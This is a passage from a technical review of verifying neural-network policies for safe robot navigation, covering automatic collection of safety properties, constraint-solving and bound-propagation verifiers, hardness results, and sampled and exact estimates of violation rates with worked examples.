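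Emptying the list also makes merging depend on whether the episode continues after a crash. In these experiments, hitting a simulated obstacle doesn't end the episode, so the robot can collide many times in one run and CROP can compare the collisions. If the first crash ended the episode, as it might with a real machine, the list would never hold more than one property and CROP would have nothing to merge. It would then produce one small box per failure, much like the method of Marchesini and colleagues.

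Each property takes little storage because, with 23 inputs, it consists of 46 interval bounds and the number of an action. Using the properties during training takes a lot of computation, because the program samples 10,000 inputs from each one to estimate the violation rate. A designer could save every property to an archive before emptying the working list, then use the archive to check the network after training. Somebody would first have to examine the merged boxes, since some may forbid safe actions. Emptying the list after each episode prevents a bad merge from absorbing new failures for the rest of the training.

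### How many properties the methods used

With the generated property, at least one property applied every time Marchesini and colleagues' robot was in an unsafe state. Without it, the average was below one.

Marzari and colleagues made a similar comparison among fixed obstacles. One agent used five hand-written properties throughout training. CROP used many more, and the number tended to rise towards the end. They plot the counts as curves, but another of their results gives a rough figure. They use the number of sampled inputs to convert a difference of 0.09 percentage points in the violation rate into 180 fewer collisions, and 5.87 points into 11,740. Both conversions imply 200,000 sampled inputs, or about 20 properties at 10,000 inputs each. Their two conversions for moving obstacles give the same total.

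It is less clear what the 20 properties are. Marzari and colleagues describe the count as the number of properties that contain the unsafe state and forbid the action taken there. But two boxes that contain the same state overlap in every input, so CROP should treat them as similar and merge them. A few overlaps could remain, because a merge can enlarge a box until it reaches another, but 20 seems too many. More probably, the count covers all the properties collected so far in the episode, which the last step of the pseudo-code also uses to calculate the penalty.

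They interpret the rise towards the end of training as a sign that the agent finds borderline cases that hand-written properties would miss. That may be right, since a trained robot no longer makes the obvious mistakes and its remaining failures could well be more varied. But a higher count doesn't by itself mean better coverage, because lowering β would merge fewer boxes and so raise the count without any new failures.

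The agents trained with CROP also collided less often among fixed obstacles than those trained using hand-written properties, an ordinary cost penalty or constrained training. Marzari and colleagues didn't test CROP with merging switched off or compare it with the simple fixed-size boxes, so it's unclear how much of the improvement was due to merging. Unmerged boxes may have done nearly as well, or most of the improvement may have come from the extrapolation.

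### Changes since 2023

Marzari and colleagues' September 2025 journal article concentrates on what happens once a property exists. Like the 2023 work by Marchesini and colleagues, it includes experiments on robot navigation and standard benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, but its sampled estimate of the violation rate now comes with probabilistic guarantees. These limit the error that comes from checking a sample of a box instead of all of it, but they don't show that the box itself is right. If a fifth of a merged box is harmless, even a perfect measurement of the network's behaviour there will count harmless decisions as violations.

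The collection method appears to have kept its main components in Marzari's doctoral thesis of February 2026, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*. The thesis has a section with the same title as the journal article. Its list of symbols includes a buffer of safety properties, the size of the area around an unsafe state, a similarity threshold for merging two properties, and the smallest interval that represents a potentially unsafe situation, which corresponds to ψ. The thesis presents automatic collection as a way to reduce the reliance on brittle, hand-designed specifications. Some reliance remains, because a designer who no longer has to write the boxes must still decide which readings count as dangerous.

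## How can a property be proved or refuted?

A trained network violates a property if any input in the pre-condition makes the network choose the forbidden action. The test is the same whether a designer wrote the property or a program collected it. Verifiers are programs that check whether such an input exists, and they work in two main ways.

*Constraint solving* searches for a violating input and proves the property if the search shows that none exists. *Bound propagation* calculates a range certain to contain every output the network can produce on the box, and proves the property if that range contains no unsafe output.

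A very small network shows how both work. Its inputs are the distance $d$ to an obstacle ahead, between 0 and 0.05, and the heading $g$ of the target, between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(g), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-g),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The scores of the two actions are

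$$\text{forward} = h_1 + 10d, \qquad \text{turn} = h_1 + h_2 + 0.6.$$

The property forbids "forward" everywhere in the box. At $d = 0.05$ and $g = 0.3$, for example, forward scores 0.8 and turn scores 0.9, so the robot turns.

### Search by constraint solving

A constraint solver receives the network, the pre-condition and a description of a violation as one list of conditions:

$$0 \le d \le 0.05, \quad -1 \le g \le 1, \quad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(g), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-g),$$
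$$h_1 + 10d \;\ge\; h_1 + h_2 + 0.6.$$

The last condition uses ≥ because a tie counts as a violation. If some $d$ and $g$ meet all the conditions, the answer is "satisfiable" and those values are a counterexample. If none do, the answer is "unsatisfiable" and the property holds.

Without the ReLUs, these would be linear inequalities, which standard algorithms solve quickly. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the solver can treat the two sides as separate cases. If $g \ge 0$, then $h_1 = g$ and $h_2 = 0$, and a violation requires $g + 10d \ge g + 0.6$, which means $d \ge 0.06$. If $g < 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = -g$, and a violation requires $10d \ge 0.6 - g$, which means $d > 0.06$. Both cases contradict $d \le 0.05$, which proves the property.

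A network with $n$ ReLU units can have up to $2^n$ cases. The Turtlebot network of Amir and colleagues has 32 hidden units, or up to about 4.3 billion cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to avoid most of them. The solver stores the values before and after each ReLU as two variables, which may be temporarily inconsistent. It repairs one inconsistency at a time and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing that unit five times. It also tightens the bounds on each variable during the search. Once the bounds show that a unit's input can't change sign, that unit needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the case for each of the others.

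Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and scores five possible pieces of advice. Two of the properties require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both properties for all 42 networks on which they were tested, in about 11 minutes per network on average for one and 5 minutes for the other.

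Other properties were harder to check. Reluplex took 11 hours to find a counterexample to one, which confirmed a fault already seen in simulation, and ran out of time on another that covered a large input region. It also found valid counterexamples to a third property in 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the property was too strict.

Marabou, the solver that Amir and colleagues used, grew out of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a new default search that adds up the inconsistencies between ReLU inputs and outputs and tries to reduce the total to zero. If it succeeds, it has found a violation of the property. Marabou also calculates output bounds at every stage of the search, so the two approaches now overlap considerably.

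The small network's property would hold for any upper limit on $d$ below 0.06. Designers can search for such a limit with a solver, as Amir and colleagues did when they measured how cautious their networks were. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) automates the search with a tool that uses Marabou and other verifiers. The tool checks the property at both ends of a range, then repeatedly halves the range to locate the value where the answer changes. For an upper limit on distance there is only one such value, because a property that fails on a box also fails on any larger box that contains it. Finding the limit between 0.05 and 1 to within 0.001 takes about ten checks after the two at the ends.

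### Enclosing every output

The simplest form of bound propagation passes intervals through the network. Since $g$ lies between −1 and 1, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, and $10d$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The scores therefore satisfy

$$\text{forward} \in [0,\,1.5], \qquad \text{turn} \in [0.6,\,2.6].$$

The intervals overlap, so they allow a forward score of 1.5 with a turn score of 0.6. But the network never produces those two scores together, because forward reaches 1.5 only when $g = 1$ and turn falls to 0.6 only when $g = 0$.

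An enclosure proves safety if it contains no unsafe output, because every output the network can produce lies inside it. If the enclosure contains only unsafe outputs, every input in the box is a violation. If it contains both safe and unsafe outputs, it proves nothing, because the network may never produce the unsafe ones. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues defines a violation as occurring "if and only if" the whole enclosure is unsafe. The "only if" is wrong, because a network that drives forward on half of the box breaks the property even though its enclosure also contains safe outputs.

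Bounding the difference between the scores gives a much better result:

$$\text{turn} - \text{forward} = h_2 + 0.6 - 10d \;\ge\; 0 + 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1.$$

The unit $h_1$ raises both scores equally, so it cancels out of their difference. Turn always scores at least 0.1 more than forward, which proves the property without splitting.

In a larger network the terms rarely cancel so neatly, so the verifier has to keep track of how the units depend on the inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, explain the method behind the verifier α,β-CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

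$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

In the small network, the upper lines are $h_1 \le (1+g)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-g)/2$. Adding them gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 1$, which lowers the upper bound on the turn score from 2.6 to 1.6, the true maximum. The interval bound was higher because it allowed both units to equal 1 at once.

The bound is valid for any slope $\alpha$ of the lower line from 0 to 1, but some slopes make it much tighter. For the difference between the scores, $h_2 \ge -\alpha g$ gives a lower bound of $0.1 - \alpha$. A slope of 1 gives −0.9, which is too low to prove the property, while a slope of 0 gives 0.1, which proves it. α,β-CROWN improves the slopes by repeated small adjustments, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

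A negative lower bound neither proves nor refutes the property. The bound of −0.9 is negative even though no input makes forward score higher than turn. If the constant in the turn score were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the best lower bound would be −0.1, and the property would actually be violated, because at $d = 0.05$ and $g = 0.3$ forward would score 0.8 and turn 0.7.

A safety property can be awkward to bound when there are more than two actions. Suppose the property allows a robot to turn left or right but not drive forward. A verifier could prove it by showing that left always scores higher than forward, or that right always does. But a good network turns left for some targets and right for others, so both claims may fail somewhere in the box even though the property holds. The verifier must then bound the higher of the two scores or split the box. Checking that a network keeps the same action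 throughout a box is simpler, because the verifier can compare that action with each of the others separately.

### Splitting the problem

When the bounds are inconclusive, a verifier can divide the problem and calculate new bounds for each part, a method known as *branch-and-bound*. It stops working on a part once it has proved that part safe, and it can stop altogether if it finds a counterexample. Splitting the heading $g$ makes the separate intervals for forward and turn work in the small network, but only after many divisions:

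| Range of $g$ | Forward at most | Turn at least | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | proved |
| 0 to 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | undecided |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | undecided |
| 0 to 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.6 | proved |
| 0.9375 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.5375 | proved |

For positive headings, $h_1$ contributes to both scores. The interval calculation uses its highest value to bound the forward score and its lowest to bound the turn score, so the error equals the width of the piece. The true margin is only 0.1, so these pieces must be narrower than 0.1. Repeated halving needs 16 pieces on the positive side and one on the negative side. If the true margin were 0.01, the positive side would need 128.

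Each extra input multiplies the number of pieces. Cutting each of the 13 inputs in Marchesini and colleagues' Turtlebot property into 16 parts would give $16^{13}$ boxes, or about 4.5 quadrillion. Verifiers split selectively and need far fewer boxes than a full grid, but dividing inputs still works best when there are few of them. In one of its parallel modes, Marabou by default divides the input intervals for networks with at most ten inputs and splits on ReLU units for networks with more.

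Splitting on a ReLU unit makes it exactly linear in each part. In the small network, the two cases $g \ge 0$ and $g < 0$ are enough if the verifier then keeps $h_1$ and $h_2$ as functions of $g$. In a larger network, the condition that a deep unit's input is positive can't be written as a simple interval on the network's inputs, and earlier bound propagation methods left it out. Wang and colleagues include it with a Lagrange multiplier $\beta$, the same device that constrained training uses for its cost budget. On image-recognition benchmarks, their method was up to a thousand times faster than branch-and-bound methods that solve a linear program for every part.

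### Why the problem is hard

Katz and colleagues showed that checking properties of ReLU networks is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

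$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\bigr).$$

The output $y$ is 1 if at least one of the three terms is true and 0 otherwise. A further unit adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, so its output is $n$ exactly when every clause is true. Finding an input that produces this output therefore solves the formula. This makes the problem *NP-hard*, which means that a method that could solve it quickly for every ReLU network could also quickly solve every problem in the class NP, including 3-SAT. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

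A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the construction needs extra units to exclude ambiguous values. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identifies and repairs flaws in this part of the original proof. It also shows that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In theory, the problem becomes easier if the number of ReLU units is fixed, because a program can then solve a linear problem for each combination of cases in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the network. However, the Turtlebot's 32 units already give about 4.3 billion combinations.

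NP-hardness describes the worst case as networks grow, so a particular robot's network may still be easy to check. Amir and colleagues obtained a result on collisions for all 780 of their networks. Even so, engineers should expect some checks to run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 60,000 checks on image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on about 5 per cent. A timeout leaves the property neither proved nor refuted, so counting it as a pass would be a serious mistake.

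The size of the input box can affect verification time as much as the size of the network. In one of Katz and colleagues' tests, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that an ACAS Xu network gave the same advice for every input within 0.01 of a chosen point. Increasing the distance to 0.1 raised the time to about four hours. Most intervals in a hand-written Turtlebot property cover the full range of their inputs, so even a small policy network can be difficult to check.

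### How far to trust the answer

A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. A proof is harder to check, since it may depend on millions of steps inside a program that could have bugs. Marabou can produce a certificate that a separate program checks step by step, but only some of its features support this. In 2024, Wu and colleagues listed parallel solving among the features that didn't yet support certificates.

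The annual verifier competition that Ladner and colleagues describe awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. One set of tests uses the hardness proof to encode 100 logic formulas as networks. Because the organisers know in advance which formulas have a solution, they can catch a verifier that claims to have proved something false. Such tests look especially worthwhile because the developers of Vibecheck, the second-placed tool in 2026, had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

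Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, whereas the robot's computer rounds every number. In the small network, turn wins by at least 0.1, so ordinary rounding errors are too small to change the action. If the margin were close to zero, the proof might not hold for the software on the robot. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its safeguards did not guarantee a correct result. Under the competition's stricter 2026 rules, a counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof if it breaks the property only within a small numerical tolerance.

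An answer of "unsatisfiable" isn't always a proof. SobolBox, another tool in the 2026 competition, can give that answer after sampling the network's outputs and searching for extreme values. Its developer calls such results high-confidence but unsound, because the search may miss a violation. They belong with sampled estimates, even though the output file looks the same as it would for a proof.

### Which tools scale on policy networks

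α,β-CROWN won the competition in 2021 and again in 2026, when it finished ahead of 12 other tools. But many of the competition's tests concern image classifiers, so the ranking is only indirect evidence about policy networks. The comparison in the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues is more relevant. They ran verifiers on ACAS Xu and on networks trained for three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and bringing an aircraft into formation with another.

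Many of the tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu but differed more on the control tasks. As the number of checks grew, bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, a toolkit that also combines bounds with splitting, scaled well across the benchmarks. Marzari and colleagues still recommend constraint solvers for debugging, where an engineer wants a concrete counterexample. For repeated checks over many states, they recommend methods that relax the network into linear bounds, or probabilistic methods that give up certainty for speed.

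This supports trying α,β-CROWN first, but the test conditions were narrow. All the policies were fully connected ReLU networks that chose from a short list of actions, and the properties concerned sensor noise around a given state. Noise boxes are usually much smaller than a hand-written region that covers every target position. Since proof times can rise steeply with box size, a tool that handles thousands of noise checks may still be too slow for one broad safety property. The comparison also covers only yes-or-no verification, not the harder problem of measuring how much of a box is unsafe.

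### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy has a *hidden state*, a set of internal numbers that summarises what it has observed so far. The same sensor readings can therefore lead to different actions. A robot in front of a wall might turn left if its hidden state records an obstacle on the right, and drive forward if its hidden state is different. To prove that the robot never drives forward there, a verifier has to cover every input in the box and every hidden state that a real sequence of observations could produce.

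Nobody knows how to efficiently describe the set of hidden states that histories can produce. Putting an interval around each value in the hidden state covers the whole set, but it also includes combinations that no history could produce, so the verifier may report a violation that can't happen. Marzari and colleagues note that existing methods unroll the network for a fixed number of steps, simplify its memory to a finite list of states, or require a known model of the environment. Unrolling leaves longer histories unchecked, and the other two approaches need a lot of computation when the memory or the time span is large.

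Transformers, which process a sequence by weighing its elements against one another, are also hard to verify because their attention mechanism uses smooth functions and products of variables. Unlike a ReLU, these can't be made linear by splitting them into a few cases. Verifiers can still bound them, and α,β-CROWN supports transformers. One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of two transformers, but they are small image classifiers with two or three layers, tested on tiny changes to fixed-size images. A transformer policy may receive a history that grows with every step, which existing methods struggle to represent faithfully or at scale.

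## How much of an unsafe region does the policy get wrong?

A counterexample proves that a network breaks a property, but the network may do so at one odd combination of readings or across most of the region. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, distinguish these cases by the *violation rate*, the share of the pre-condition's volume in which the network breaks the post-condition:

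$$v = \frac{\operatorname{vol}\{x \in X : f_k(x) \ge \max_{i \ne k} f_i(x)\}}{\operatorname{vol}(X)}.$$

If a verifier has proved the property, the rate is zero. A rate of zero means the property holds, except possibly where two scores tie along a line or surface that has no volume.

The small network of the previous section satisfied its property. Raising the weight on the distance $d$ from 10 to 14 breaks it:

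$$\text{forward} = h_1 + 14d, \qquad \text{turn} = h_1 + h_2 + 0.6.$$

Since $h_1$ cancels, forward wins or ties wherever $14d \ge 0.6 + h_2$. For positive headings $g$, $h_2$ is 0 and the condition becomes $d \ge 0.0429$, which is the top seventh of the range from 0 to 0.05. Half of the headings are positive, so this strip fills a fourteenth of the box, or 7.14 per cent. For negative headings, $h_2 = -g$ and the strip narrows to zero at $g = -0.1$, adding a triangle that fills 0.36 per cent of the box. The violation rate is therefore 7.5 per cent.

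The rate depends on the box as well as the network. If the designer had written the property for positive headings only, the same network would have a rate of 14.3 per cent.

### Exact counting

A program can calculate the rate with an ordinary verifier. The verifier checks whether a piece of the region contains any inputs that violate the rule, and whether it contains any that respect it. If the piece contains only one kind of input, the program counts the whole piece as violating or safe. If it contains both, the program halves the piece and checks each half the same way. At the end, it adds up the volumes of the violating pieces.

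In the small network, suppose the program cuts the box at $g = 0$ and then halves the distance range three times, each time keeping to the undecided part. This shows that at least 6.25 per cent of the box violates the property and at least 75 per cent is safe, so the violation rate lies between 6.25 and 25 per cent. Further cuts tighten these bounds but never give the exact rate, because the edge of the strip lies at six sevenths of the distance range, a point that repeated halving never reaches exactly.

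An exact counter of this kind therefore needs the inputs to have a smallest step. Marzari and colleagues treat the inputs as a fine grid, and their count is exact for that grid. In their worked example, two inputs take 101 values each, and 8,951 of the 10,201 combinations (87.7 per cent) violate the property.

Most of the computation happens along the boundary between safe and violating inputs. Halving the width of the pieces roughly doubles the number needed to cover the boundary when there are two inputs, and can multiply it by $2^{12}$, or 4,096, when there are 13. Marzari and colleagues' exact counter took more than three hours on each of three networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, and hadn't finished after 24 hours on networks with five inputs.

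A better implementation is unlikely to remove this difficulty altogether. The hardness proof in the previous section turns a logic formula into a network, and each solution of the formula corresponds to one violating input. Counting violations therefore also counts solutions, which makes the problem *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every counting problem in the class #P. Even a rough count is hard to guarantee, because a method that always came within a factor of two would distinguish zero violations from one or more, and so would decide whether the formula has a solution.

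### Estimating the rate by sampling

The alternative that needs less computation is to draw $m$ inputs at random from the region, run the network on each, and divide the number of violations by $m$. In 2023, Marchesini and colleagues compared this method with ProVe, an exact counter that processes many pieces of the region in parallel on a graphics card. They took ten Turtlebot networks from random points in training and measured how often each violated the three hand-written collision properties.

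| Method | Mean violation rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| ProVe | 76.53% | 2 min 37 s |
| 100 samples | 76.00% | 0.053 s |
| 1,000 samples | 76.13% | 0.056 s |
| 10,000 samples | 76.17% | 0.060 s |

The estimate from 10,000 samples is within 0.36 percentage points of ProVe's figure, which took about 2,600 times as long to compute. Sampling more points added almost no time, because the program passes them all through the network in one batch.

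The averages make the small samples look more accurate than they are. With 100 samples, the typical random error for a single network is about 4 percentage points, but much of it cancels out when averaged over ten networks and three properties. A training program calculates the violation penalty for one network at a time, so it can't average out the error across networks.

The estimate is below ProVe's figure for every property and sample size, although random errors should fall on both sides. If each network had its own sample, the last row rests on 300,000 points, and a gap of 0.36 is more than four times the typical random error. ProVe may count some undecided pieces as violations, which would be harmless here but would matter for a network that rarely fails.

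These networks' failure rates were all above 70 per cent in the comparison, so the test is little help in judging rare violations, which are what an engineer would look for in a finished robot.

Statistics can fill some of that gap. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an estimate $\hat v$ from $m$ independent samples is far from the true rate:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat v - v| \ge t\bigr) \le 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

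Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and $m$ to 10,000 gives $t = 0.0136$. The estimate is then within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95 per cent confidence. With 100 samples, the margin is 13.6 points. Neither margin depends on the number of inputs or the size of the network, so sampling remains practical where exact counting fails.

A margin of 1.4 points is of little use if the true rate is 0.1 per cent, but a sample with no violations gives a tighter limit. If the rate is $v$, the chance of seeing no violation in $m$ draws is $(1-v)^m$. For 10,000 draws, this falls to 5 per cent when $v$ is about 0.0003. An engineer who finds no violation can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is at most about 0.03 per cent. The rate may still be above zero, since a network that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of showing no violation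 in a sample of that size.

With many inputs, a small volume need not mean a freak case. Suppose a robot has 23 inputs, like the one in the CROP experiments, and its network fails whenever every input lies in the upper half of its interval. The violating box is half as wide as the region in every direction, but it fills only

$$0.5^{23} = \frac{1}{8{,}388{,}608}$$

of the volume, or about one part in 8 million. A sample of 10,000 has roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting it, and a 95 per cent chance would take about 25 million samples. By contrast, a mistake that depends only on the front reading, and occurs in half of that reading's interval, fills half the region. Sampling is good at finding mistakes that depend on few inputs and poor at finding those that need many inputs to line up. A complete verifier searches for both, if it finishes.

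When several properties apply at once, Marchesini and colleagues pool the samples, drawing the same number from each pre-condition. The pooled violation rate therefore gives every property equal weight, regardless of its size or importance. If a network violates one property everywhere and never violates 19 others, the pooled rate is 5 per cent. That may be adequate as a training signal, but an engineer checking a finished network should check each property separately.

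For estimating the violation rate alone, plain random sampling looks like a better choice than a more elaborate estimator such as Marzari and colleagues' CountingProVe. CountingProVe finds some violations by sampling, cuts the region so that half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until an exact counter can handle the remaining piece, then scales the result back up. For one ACAS Xu aircraft network, it took four hours to place the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent, with at least 99 per cent confidence. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) later ran a million plain random samples on the same network and property and got 2.65 per cent in half a second. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error is 0.16 percentage points at the same confidence.

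### Mapping the violating inputs

An engineer who wants to retrain the network on its weak spots needs a description of the violating inputs, which the rate doesn't provide. The set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs is called the *preimage* of those outputs, and several tools approximate it as a collection of simple shapes.

*PREMAP* (2024) introduced a tool of that name which uses the linear bounds described in the previous section. For the small network, the quantity to bound is the margin by which forward beats turn:

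$$\text{forward} - \text{turn} = 14d - 0.6 - h_2.$$

Over the whole box, $h_2$ lies between 0 and $(1-g)/2$. Substituting the upper limit gives a small triangle, with 0.7 per cent of the volume, where forward certainly wins. Substituting the lower limit gives a region with 14.3 per cent of the volume, outside which forward certainly loses. The true region has 7.5 per cent. Splitting $h_2$ into its two cases makes the margin exactly linear on each side of $g = 0$, so the inner and outer regions both match the true one. Repeated halving could never give this exact match, but a single split can because its pieces can have slanted edges.

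Larger networks need many cuts. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, explain that PREMAP always cuts the piece where the approximation and the preimage differ most in volume. PREMAP2, their successor to it, is at least ten times as fast on control tasks. The tool proves that every input in the inner region produces the specified output, but it only estimates the region's *coverage*, the share of the whole preimage that the region contains, because it measures both volumes by sampling.

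ε-ProVe, from the 2023 enumeration paper by Marzari and colleagues, does without linear bounds. It draws 3,500 random inputs from a box. If all of them are safe, it labels the box safe; if all violate the property, it labels the box unsafe; otherwise it splits the box and draws again. The result can be a very long list. RF-ProVe, which Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, designed to shorten it, trains many small decision trees on labelled random inputs. Each tree cuts the region into boxes. RF-ProVe collects the boxes that appear to contain only inputs with the specified output, and tests most of them with new samples.

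The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues repeats the results of that paper. Each cell gives the coverage, the share of the map that is wrong, and the run time.

| Method | VCAS | CartPole | LunarLander | Dubins rejoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100%, 0%, 6,352 s | – | – | – |
| PREMAP | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 75.5%, 0%, 32.4 s | 75.1%, 0%, 85.4 s | 78.7%, 0%, 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 76.5%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.5%, 0.5%, 12.2 s | 85.0%, 0.3%, 260 s |
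| RF-ProVe | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s | 75.6%, 0.3%, 59 s | 90.1%, 0.3%, 66 s |

VCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and the other columns are the three control tasks from the survey's verifier comparison. On VCAS, exact enumeration took an hour and three quarters and RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds, but approximate methods such as RF-ProVe could stop once they had covered 90 per cent. The targets for the control tasks were 75 per cent for CartPole and LunarLander and 90 per cent for Dubins rejoin, which only RF-ProVe reached. ε-ProVe was faster than RF-ProVe on CartPole and LunarLander. RF-ProVe's clearer advantage is that its maps have fewer pieces. On Dubins rejoin, its map consists of 136 boxes, against 4,929 for ε-ProVe and 1,002 pieces for PREMAP.

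The survey labels the coverage column as coverage of the unsafe preimage, which is misleading for VCAS. In the VCAS tests, the tools mapped the inputs for which the network's first output scores highest, and nothing in the set-up makes that output unsafe. The figures are a fair test of mapping speed but don't measure how dangerous the aircraft networks are.

An engineer who uses a map of unsafe regions to find examples for retraining can manage without a tenth of the violating inputs. The omission is more serious in a control layer that steers a robot away from the mapped regions, such as the one in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025). Mapping the safe inputs and treating everything else as unsafe is more cautious for this purpose, because gaps in the map then restrict the robot's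 movement, whereas gaps in a map of unsafe inputs could cause a collision.

### What the probabilistic guarantees cover

ε-ProVe's main guarantee follows from the same reasoning as the clean sample. Let $R$ be the share of a box that should be safe. If the true share is lower, the chance that $n$ random inputs all turn out safe is less than $R^n$. For $R = 0.995$, this drops to one in a thousand at $n = 1{,}378$. A map contains many boxes, however, and each is another opportunity for bad luck. To have 99.9 per cent confidence in 10,000 boxes at once, ε-ProVe needs about 3,215 inputs per box, which is why Marzari and colleagues settled on 3,500.

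A box labelled safe can still contain violations of the property, but with 99.9 per cent confidence they make up at most 0.5 per cent of the box. The 99.9 per cent describes how reliable the sampling is, not how often the robot acts safely. Marzari and colleagues ran ProVe on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe for a two-input network. Only two contained any violations, and the worse of them had a violation rate of 0.049 per cent, about a tenth of what the guarantee allows.

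The companion guarantee on coverage is much weaker than it looks. If the safe inputs can be divided into boxes at least $k$ times as wide as the smallest box ε-ProVe considers, the map covers at least

$$\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^{d}$$

of them, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With $k = 10$, that is 64 per cent for two inputs and 5.5 per cent for 13. The theorem also requires the smallest box to have a volume greater than $1 - R$, which is 0.005 in the experiments. With five inputs scaled from 0 to 1, such a box is more than a third as wide as the whole region. No box can then be three times as wide, $k$ is at most 2, and the guaranteed coverage is zero. This applies to the five-input ACAS Xu networks and even more to the robot networks with 22 inputs. In practice, ε-ProVe did far better than its theorem, finding on average all but 1.3 per cent of the safe volume and missing 5.3 per cent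 in the worst case. Those figures mostly come from comparison with random samples, though, so they are measurements and not guarantees.

RF-ProVe tests each box with 1,378 inputs, which gives 99.9 per cent confidence for that box alone. For 136 boxes together, the same calculation gives only about 87 per cent confidence. RF-ProVe also accepts a box without new samples if at least 1,378 training inputs lie inside it. Those inputs are a poor test because the box was fitted to them. Neither problem seems to have caused much error in the experiments, where the measured error stayed within the 0.5 per cent limit, and both are easy to fix with more samples.

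Its coverage theorem also requires too many training inputs to be practical. At the chosen tree depth, it needs at least 1.4 billion on CartPole, which has four input variables, whereas Marzari and colleagues used 20,000. The coverage in the table comes from a separate sample of 10,000 inputs.

Another 2025 method, PT-LiRPA, instead bounds the probability of an unsafe action within a region, according to the survey by Marzari and colleagues. It adds probabilistic reasoning to linear bounds, assumes no particular kind of sensor noise, and produces no map. The survey classes its guarantee as probabilistic, although the method resembles bound propagation.

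The probabilistic guarantees in the 2025 journal article by Marzari and colleagues cover the sampling error in the violation value used in training. In 2023, Marchesini and colleagues warned that their own estimate did not formally guarantee the policy's behaviour. That estimate also came from random samples, so Hoeffding's inequality would have given it a margin of error too.

### Volume and frequency

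In the counting paper, Marzari and colleagues suggest reading the violation rate as the probability that the network breaks the property. This is correct if inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the region, but a robot's inputs are not, because they depend on the rooms it drives through and on its own earlier decisions.

The share of the box in which a network breaks the property can differ greatly from how often a robot breaks it in use. The small network breaks the property in 7.5 per cent of the box, nearly all of it in the strip with distances from 0.0429 to 0.05. A robot approaching a wall from open space enters the box at 0.05, so if it moves forward by less than 0.007 between readings, its first reading inside the box is always in the strip. The network then chooses forward whenever the target heading is positive. If positive and negative headings are equally common, the robot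 breaks the property on at least half of its approaches. A robot with the same network that started every run at a distance of 0.03 and turned away at once would never break the property.

Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability density of the inputs that the robot meets inside the region. The frequency of violations is then

$$\int_X \mathbf{1}[x \text{ violates the property}]\;\rho(x)\,dx,$$

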